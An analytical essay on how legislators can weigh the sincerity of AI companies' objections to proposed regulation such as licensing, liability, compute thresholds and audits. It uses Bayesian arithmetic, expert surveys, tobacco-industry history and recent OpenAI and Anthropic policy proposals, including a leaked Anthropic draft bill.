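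Survey organisers should define the clusters by shared employers, funders and co-authors before seeing the answers, because anyone who draws them afterwards can choose boundaries that favour one side. People in one cluster may agree because the evidence is good, and the formula can't distinguish that from imitation. Agreement between clusters is more convincing. If a safety group funded by Coefficient and a university security laboratory with no AI funding both thought audits should wait, a legislator would learn more from their agreement than from fifty signatures from either one.

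## What expert disagreement implies about a company's sincerity

Suppose that 40 percent of a fair comparison group agree with Tarn that compulsory audits should wait for accredited auditors. A legislator still has to decide how much that should improve her opinion of Tarn. She can get a rough answer from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, if she also estimates the chance that a company would raise the objection simply because it benefits from doing so.

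### Turning a share of experts into a probability

Suppose 200 companies face the same bill. Half are sincere and object only if they believe the objection. The other half are purely self-interested and say whatever benefits them. A sincere company objects with probability q, and a self-interested one with probability p. The share of independent experts who agree with the objection is a reasonable estimate of q, because a sincere company that knows the subject should agree with it about as often as they do.

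If q is 0.2 and p is 0.9, 20 sincere companies and 90 self-interested ones object. Any one of these 110 objections therefore has an 18 percent chance of coming from a sincere company (20 ÷ 110). When the two kinds of company are equally common, the formula is:

P(sincere | objects) = q ÷ (q + p)

The left-hand side is the probability that a company is sincere, given that it objects. The table keeps p at 0.9 and varies q. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or q for a real bill.

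| Independent experts who share the objection (q) | Sincere companies that object | Self-interested companies that object | Chance that an objector is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 36 percent |

Before Tarn speaks, its chance of being sincere is 50 percent. If almost no independent expert shares its objection, the chance drops to 5 percent, but if half do, it drops only to 36 percent. Expert disagreement therefore removes much of the evidence against Tarn. The convenient objection still counts against Tarn, though, because a self-interested company would have been more likely than a sincere one to raise it. The chance rises above 50 percent only if q is greater than p.

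The even split between the two kinds of company is also an assumption. A legislator who already trusts Tarn because of its record might start out 80 percent confident that it is sincere, which is odds of 4 to 1. She multiplies those odds by q ÷ p. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.9, they fall to about 2.2 to 1, so she should still be 69 percent confident, because expert disagreement matters less to her than Tarn's record does.

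Tarn would reveal more about its sincerity by accepting a rule that costs it money. With the same values, 50 sincere companies and 10 self-interested ones would accept the rule, so a company that accepts it has an 83 percent chance of being sincere.

A self-interested company may also believe what it says. If its executives are as likely as independent experts to believe the objection, then when q is 0.5, 45 of the 90 self-interested objectors believe it, as do all 50 sincere ones. That makes 95 of the 140 objectors, or 68 percent. But only 36 percent would have kept quiet if they had believed otherwise. The lower figure matters more to a legislator who has to rely on Tarn's word, because a company that would object either way gives her no information by objecting.

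### Why a correct objection can still hurt an honest company

In *Political Correctness*, the economist Morris (2001) studied what happens when an honest adviser has to say what a biased one would say. In the model, an adviser with imperfect information tells a policymaker which of two situations he faces. The adviser either shares the policymaker's aims or always pushes for the same decision. A biased adviser resembles a company that objects to every rule. If the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, and an honest one would object half the time, an objection lowers the probability that the adviser is honest from 50 to 33 percent.

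An adviser whose objection proves correct recovers only part of the credibility lost by objecting. Suppose an honest adviser's information is correct 80 percent of the time. When an objection proves correct, an honest adviser had an 80 percent chance of raising it and a biased one was certain to, so the chance that the adviser is honest is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44 percent. That is higher than the 17 percent that follows a mistaken objection, but still below 50 percent.

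An honest adviser who expects to be consulted again can foresee this, so she may hide a true objection to protect her reputation. If she cares enough about her reputation, the policymaker learns nothing from her advice. A legislator who treats every convenient objection as a sign of bad faith could similarly teach honest companies to praise rules they expect to fail. But suspicion also restrains biased advisers and helps identify them. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm, depending on the circumstances.

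Even a suspect objection is some evidence about the rule. In the same example, the policymaker should raise his estimate that the objection is correct from 50 to 60 percent. He would raise it to 80 percent if he knew the adviser was honest.

### Four objections or one outlook?

Suppose Tarn objects to licensing, strict liability, compute thresholds and mandatory audits, and half of independent experts share each objection. A sincere company that decided about each instrument separately would have a 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, chance of objecting to all four. For a self-interested company, the chance would be 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The chance that Tarn is sincere would then be 9 percent, compared with 36 percent after a single objection.

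But people rarely decide about these rules separately, because their broader beliefs affect their views on several at once. Someone who distrusts both officials and juries, for example, may oppose all four. If a single outlook determines someone's position on all four, the last three objections add no information. A sincere company would raise all four half the time and a self-interested one 90 percent of the time, so the probability that the company is sincere would stay at 36 percent.

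The truth is probably in between. Suppose half of the experts are sceptics who have an 80 percent chance of opposing each instrument, while the other half have a 20 percent chance. Half of the experts still oppose each instrument, but about 21 percent oppose all four, compared with 6 percent if they judged each instrument independently. If a self-interested company still has a 66 percent chance of raising all four objections, the chance that Tarn is sincere is 24 percent.

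Some evidence suggests that experts' views come in bundles of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the arguments of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain, and found that four of their disagreements followed from a single earlier one. The clusters that Field found among AI experts also suggest a shared outlook, though many of the correlations were modest. Academics were nearly as sceptical as industry staff. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks 3.27 on average, compared with 3.57 for industry staff and 1.57 for safety researchers. However, both studies are about AI risk, so neither measures how often experts who oppose one instrument also oppose another.

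A coherent sceptic can therefore look just like a lobbyist, since both oppose every bill and may use the same arguments. To tell them apart, a legislator needs a case where scepticism and profit would lead a company to take different positions. If Tarn really doubts that officials can judge models, it should also oppose measures that a lobbyist would welcome, such as a licence that would keep its rivals out of the market or a law that would protect it from lawsuits once officials have approved its model.

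### The private-sector gap in the OECD survey

A legislator who knows only that experts disagree can estimate q but not p. If 20 percent of independent experts object to a rule and 20 percent of self-interested companies would too, an objection leaves Tarn's chance of being sincere at 50 percent. If 90 percent of self-interested companies would object, the chance falls to 18 percent. Experts disagree equally in both cases, so the difference between their rate of objection and that of self-interested companies matters more than whether experts disagree.

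The OECD survey gives a rough idea of that gap for one question, whether to use compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny. Schuett and colleagues report that the private-sector average (−0.167) was 0.955 lower than everyone else's (0.788), almost a full step on the survey's scale. The published confidence interval for the difference, −0.148 to −0.43, doesn't contain −0.955. The first number is probably a misprint for −1.48, which would put −0.955 exactly at the interval's centre.

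If this is a 95 percent interval, the difference is more than three times its standard error. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, even among 98 statements. So if Tarn opposes this use of compute, its position appeals much more to people in business than to others.

The gap could help Tarn on a different statement, that the limits of current model tests make it hard to set capability thresholds. Participants outside the private sector agreed with this more strongly (1.455, against 0.667 in the private sector). If Tarn complains that these tests are unreliable, it is repeating a concern that independent experts may hold more strongly than companies do. For this kind of objection, q could exceed p, and raising it would then make Tarn more credible.

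These averages can't go directly into the formula because they combine mild and strong opinions, so they don't show what share of each group objects. The private-sector group was also small, and not all of its members worked for frontier developers. The participants who agreed to be named included people from Google and Microsoft, but also from the accounting firm PwC and Holistic AI, which sells tools for governing AI. A compute threshold would impose no duties on most accounting firms, and more scrutiny could bring Holistic AI more customers.

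Even a survey of frontier developers' staff wouldn't measure p directly, because some of them would answer sincerely. Suppose 45 percent of the staff object to a rule, compared with 15 percent of independent experts. If half the staff are sincere and object at the same rate as the experts, 75 percent of the other half must object. A legislator who used 0.45 for p would put Tarn's chance of being sincere at 25 percent, when it should be 17 percent.

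### When self-interest favours a licence

A value of 0.9 for p assumes that a self-interested company almost always opposes regulation. That may be a fair guess for strict liability, but it is a poor one for licensing, which Sam Altman suggested in 2023 for models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal, according to Wheeler's Brookings essay.

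Like the broadcasting licences Wheeler described, an AI licence could enrich the companies that hold it. Suppose a licence costs Tarn $20 million per model but keeps out rivals that would have taken $60 million of its profit. A purely self-interested Tarn would ask for the licence, but would oppose it if the review also delayed its release and cost it another $100 million. Its position depends on how fast officials work and how close its rivals are.

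Altman's proposal would have exempted developers below the threshold, so the first costs would have fallen on OpenAI and a few others. That makes it look less like an attempt to crush start-ups. But the requirement would have reached a start-up just as it became a serious competitor, so a self-interested leader could still have gained from it.

Suppose half of independent experts oppose licensing, sincere companies divide the same way, and p for licensing is 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of self-interested companies would object. If a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested at the outset, an objection raises the chance that it is sincere from 50 to 56 percent. A request for licensing lowers that chance to 45 percent, because 60 percent of self-interested companies would support licensing and only half of sincere ones would, so such a request is poor evidence of public spirit.

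Altman's position later changed. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had raised dozens of times in his 2023 testimony. The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mostly representing the business and fitting in with the political mood.

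That guess is plausible, but a reversal alone doesn't prove it. Honest people do change their minds about AI rules, as Ramakrishnan did about relying on liability. Suppose a sincere executive had a 20 percent chance of changing position in this way within two years, and a self-interested one had a 60 percent chance once Washington's priorities changed. If we had thought the executive equally likely to be either, the reversal would lower the chance of sincerity from 50 percent to 25 percent.

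### Two developers, two answers

By June 2026, OpenAI supported mandatory testing of AI models but not mandatory government approval. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department's CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman asked Congress to spend more on testing and to reject any requirement for approval. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI asked for mandatory rules with evaluation "gates" before deployment.

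Anthropic, by contrast, wanted the government to have the power to block releases, as it also said during the dispute over Fable. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* combined this power with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. It came out eight days after OpenAI's proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the two proposals, called their answers sharply different.

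Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The proposal's details weaken that accusation, because the rules would burden Anthropic and spare most small rivals. They would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. But Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so strict tests might hurt it less than OpenAI, or even win it customers.

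The two companies sell similar products, yet they disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a release. Either they believe different things or their interests differ in ways outsiders can't easily see. In both cases, a legislator would be wrong to use one value of p for every developer.

She should also vary p by instrument. The table uses guesses for a leading developer like Tarn and assumes that 30 percent of independent experts share each objection.

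| Instrument | Why a self-interested leader might object | Why it might not | Illustrative p | Chance that an objector is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Delays cost sales | Licences can keep rivals out | 0.5 | 38 percent |
| Strict liability | It pays even for harm it took care to prevent | Smaller rivals may struggle to get insurance | 0.9 | 25 percent |
| Compute thresholds | The duties fall mainly on leading developers | Most of the duties are cheap, and the developer knows in advance when they apply | 0.6 | 33 percent |
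| Mandatory audits | Auditors cost money and may find problems | A good report reassures customers and may prevent stricter rules | 0.4 | 43 percent |

The low value for audits reflects what developers have recently supported. OpenAI's June proposal included yearly independent audits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* later reported that the company supported a bill to make them compulsory. Anthropic's proposal would also require outside evaluation. If large developers accept these checks, the cost alone probably doesn't force a company to oppose them. An objection from Tarn would then be better evidence of what it believes, unless Tarn has something to hide that its rivals don't.

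## Where the comparison with independent experts fails

Once Tarn learns that legislators trust an objection more when independent experts share it, Tarn has a reason to search for such objections, help the scholars who hold them, and keep quiet about everything else. Tarn's executives may also come to believe an objection because it suits them, in which case they will be sincere but unreliable.

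### Borrowed and selected objections

If Tarn's lobbyist wanted to stop a yearly audit, Tarn's testimony might cite what Guha and colleagues wrote about New York City's delayed audits of hiring software. A legislator who checked would find that the scholars are independent and the story is true. But the lobbyist would have used any argument that worked, so the legislator couldn't tell from the scholars' sincerity whether Tarn was sincere.

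A company's response to the scholars' own remedy can show whether it shares their objection or has only borrowed it. If Tarn quotes their doubts but opposes the publicly supervised audits they favour, it has taken only the part of their argument that saves it money.

Selection is harder to spot, because Tarn may believe every objection it raises. A bill might have 12 disputed design points, with half of independent experts wanting a change on each. Six of the changes would save Tarn money, such as a later start for audits, and six would cost it money, such as higher fines or a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. If Tarn's executives judged each point on its merits, they would probably want about three changes of each kind. But Tarn might tell the committee only about the three that save it money. The committee would then hear three sincere objections, each shared by half of independent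 experts, but not that Tarn also thinks the bill should be stricter in three ways. It could find out by asking Tarn for its position on all 12 points.

A company can also be selective by working out some parts of a proposal more fully than others. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed that OpenAI's June proposal specified preemption (federal law overriding state law) in far more detail than thresholds, methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. This is only weak evidence of selectivity, because nobody has settled how to measure dangerous capabilities, while a clause that overrides state law is easy to write.

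### How cigarette companies used honest research

Tobacco companies used sound research to serve their own interests. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the heads of leading American cigarette companies met a public relations adviser in New York in December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies set up a committee to fund research, and much of the research they funded over the following decades was good science about other causes of disease. R. J. Reynolds spent $45 million on one such programme, with advice from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. The programme also supported Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize.

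The companies didn't need these scientists to lie. Asbestos does cause cancer, and a company's lawyer could use that fact to suggest that nobody knew why a particular smoker had fallen ill. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The industry's own scientists had concluded by the early 1960s that smoking caused cancer, so the companies were publicly expressing a doubt that their own experts no longer shared.

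Tobacco companies kept promoting doubt after scientists had largely agreed about smoking, whereas independent experts do disagree about AI licensing and liability. Much of their dispute is about how to write a law, which no experiment can settle. AI companies therefore don't need to create disagreement, but they can still choose which side legislators hear from. No internal documents like the tobacco memos have shown that a frontier developer privately rejected the objections it made in public.

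### A model of selective sharing

The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner studied this tactic mathematically in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, scientists compare two options. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B is either better or worse than A, and nobody knows which. Say that B works 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse, and that it is in fact better. One round then goes like this:

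1. Each of 21 scientists tries B ten times and reports how often it worked.
2. The scientists read one another's reports and revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule. A success is 1.5 times as likely if B is better (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.
3. A policymaker, who does no research, reads the report of one scientist.
4. A propagandist reads the other 20 reports and forwards to the policymaker only those in which B failed more often than it worked.

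With only ten trials, bad luck makes B look worse than A in about 17 percent of studies, so the propagandist can expect to have about three such studies to forward. If B worked four times in two of them and three times in the other, together they divide the policymaker's odds that B is better by about 26 (2.25 × 2.25 × 5.1). The scientist she reads directly reports a typical six successes, which multiplies her odds by 2.25. If she started at even odds, she now thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that B is better. The scientists, who have seen all 21 reports, are almost certain that it is.

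Only the propagandist in this example is dishonest, and even the propagandist hasn't changed any numbers. The policymaker's mistake is to treat the forwarded studies as a random sample. She would do better to ask how many studies there were in total. If B were worse, about 13 of the 20 would have made it look worse, so if the propagandist can find only three, that is evidence that B is better.

Weatherall and colleagues found that small studies help the propagandist most. With 100 trials in each study instead of ten, under 2 percent of studies would give misleading results. Adding more scientists can also help the propagandist if the policymaker still listens to only a few of them, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to choose from.

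Expert opinions about a bill aren't repeated trials of the same thing, so the model can't show how much damage selective sharing does in AI policy, but it does show a weakness in the comparison. Suppose 20 of 200 independent experts share Tarn's objection. Tarn quotes all 20 in its testimony, and the committee finds ten others who disagree. Two-thirds of the experts it has heard from now support an objection that only 10 percent of the field shares. A survey that invites experts without regard to their views avoids this problem, unlike a list of scholars supplied by Tarn.

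The selective funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues warned about can have a similar effect. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner model how a company can fund scientists whose methods already favour its product, which lets them do more research and gain influence over their colleagues. Tarn could likewise fund five law professors who have always doubted audits, allowing them to hire assistants and publish twice as much.

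### Believing what is convenient

A company's staff may sincerely believe objections that serve the company's interests. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterwards.

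The students had every reason to predict accurately, yet knowing which side they were on affected how they read the evidence. AI executives also know which side they are on when they read about regulation, and they have far more at stake. They may therefore notice the weaknesses of a costly rule more easily than its strengths, and sincerely repeat the arguments of scholars who point out those weaknesses.

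Anthropic's strategy, for example, rests on a belief that suits the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can do more to pull others towards safer practices if it leads the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that leading also speeds the field up. The argument may be right, but every company would like a reason to be ahead, and outsiders can't tell how much that wish has helped to persuade Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern about AI may be genuine but still asks whether the industry should police itself, which is a more useful question for a legislator than whether Amodei is sincere.

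### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill's main limit on the government was that it could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

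| What the draft would do | Were independent experts divided? |
|---|---|
| Let evaluators work without a licence | Yes on whether to wait for accreditation, but not on doing without standards for good |
| Make the government win in court before it blocks a model | Yes on whether it should have the power at all, but many want courts involved |
| Override some state laws | Yes, though some would accept this only with a strong federal law |
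| Give officials no power to update the standards | Hardly |

The draft required outside evaluators to check developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft let evaluators certify themselves and barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them. Some experts in the accreditation dispute would start with existing auditors, so Anthropic could have found support for leaving out licences at first, but support for permanently ruling out standards would be harder to find. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

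To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model. The court would not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

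Experts who oppose licensing might think even this power too strong. Supporters of licensing also want a role for courts. Mark and Scher would let developers challenge a refusal, but their kind of licence would keep the model off the market during the challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep it available until the government wins. Mark and Scher also rely on a case in which the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack. The comparison therefore supports court review, but gives much less support to requiring imminent danger. None of the independent proposals described earlier would have a judge weigh only the harm of blocking a model.

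The damage threshold came from California's law, where it helps define the risks that developers must assess and report. The draft used the same figures to limit when the government could act. An expert who thinks 50 casualties is a sensible threshold for reporting might want a lower one for letting officials stop a model.

Independent experts do disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes supporters of preemption who fear that a patchwork of state rules will hold back innovation. An essay in Lawfare adds that companies don't train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training affect the whole country. That argument gives little support to this draft, which would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, because a company can publish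 an extra report without changing its model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let states keep full authority until a strong federal framework is in place. Even then, it would reserve to the federal government only areas with a clear link to national security, such as cybersecurity and loss of control.

The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws, so Anthropic wasn't unusual in asking to override them. But Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft also tried to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. With state laws overridden and Commerce unable to write new standards, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

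Most of these critics work for organisations that want stronger rules, and journalists tend to quote the angriest people. So their reaction represents expert opinion no better than a list of scholars chosen by Anthropic would. Their claims about the draft's contents are more useful, because anyone can check them against the text.

### Anthropic's reply and Amodei's essay

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He defended taking blocking decisions to court as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power.

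Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answered that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer knows about the case. A similar rule for AI would let the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, which is what Mowshowitz wants. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a stronger power than many critics saw in the draft.

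If the wording was an honest mistake, careless drafting should also produce some clauses that are too strict for Anthropic, so it would be suspicious if every error favoured the company. But the errors are hard to count, because parts of the draft were stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, praised its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic also had a recent reason to fear officials, who had forced it to withdraw Fable in June. It may have learned something true about government power from that experience, or found a convenient reason to resist regulation, and the text of the bill doesn't show which.

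In his second *Pace the Frontier* essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued, but that companies should pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. Some independent scholars also favour a reasonable-care standard and others want strict liability, so his position here, too, could be sincere, convenient or both.

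The essay called for much more than the October draft, but its timing makes it weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted in October. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, who were showing more interest in AI legislation, would take control of both houses of Congress in January. When the essay came out, even a company that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason to support stricter rules. But in June Amodei had supported giving the government power to block models, and in September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had urged companies to slow down. Both statements came before the leak, so the backlash can't explain them.

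EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Amodei said the team had gone beyond its task and used overly broad language on preemption. He also said he had not read the text. If so, a chief executive who sincerely wanted strong rules was running a company that offered Congress weaker ones. A congressional office that knew what Amodei believed still would not have known what the draft would do.

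### Why use the comparison at all?

Without the comparison with independent experts, critics could treat every objection from a company as bad faith. Anthropic benefits from having a court review a decision to block its models. But the Institute for Law & AI, whose researcher criticised the draft, also called it a serious problem that the government could restrict a model without due process for the company, and wanted Congress to fix this quickly. Anyone who dismissed court review as a lobbying tactic would have to dismiss the institute's view as well. With the comparison, critics can focus on the parts of the clause that independent experts don't support.

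The comparison also takes little work, and anyone can repeat it. A legislator's assistant can read the main surveys and papers on AI audits in a few days, and if the assistant gets the count wrong, the company or its critics can point out the mistake. By contrast, it took whistleblowers and lawsuits to get the tobacco companies' internal papers, most of which came out in the 1990s, about 40 years after the meeting in New York.

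A legislator should still ask what text the company would accept instead. In 2024, Anthropic objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and proposed amendments. In a passage quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it asked legislators to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how companies should prevent them. The proposal made it clear that Anthropic wanted to rely more on liability, much as Weil does. Legislators adopted many of the changes, and before the governor vetoed the bill, Amodei told him that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. A company using its objections as a pretext would more likely have raised new ones.

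Comparing what a company says in public with what it gives legislators in private is also informative. Amodei answered Calvin's criticism by listing things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53, the California law passed in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these had been to the company's disadvantage, but thought other considerations had forced it to act in several cases. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also said that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes, but its draft gave Commerce no such power over the standards for evaluators or for safe models. Cimino said that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, which might explain the omission. Congressional offices could check by asking Anthropic to add the power to its next draft and publishing what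 it sends back.
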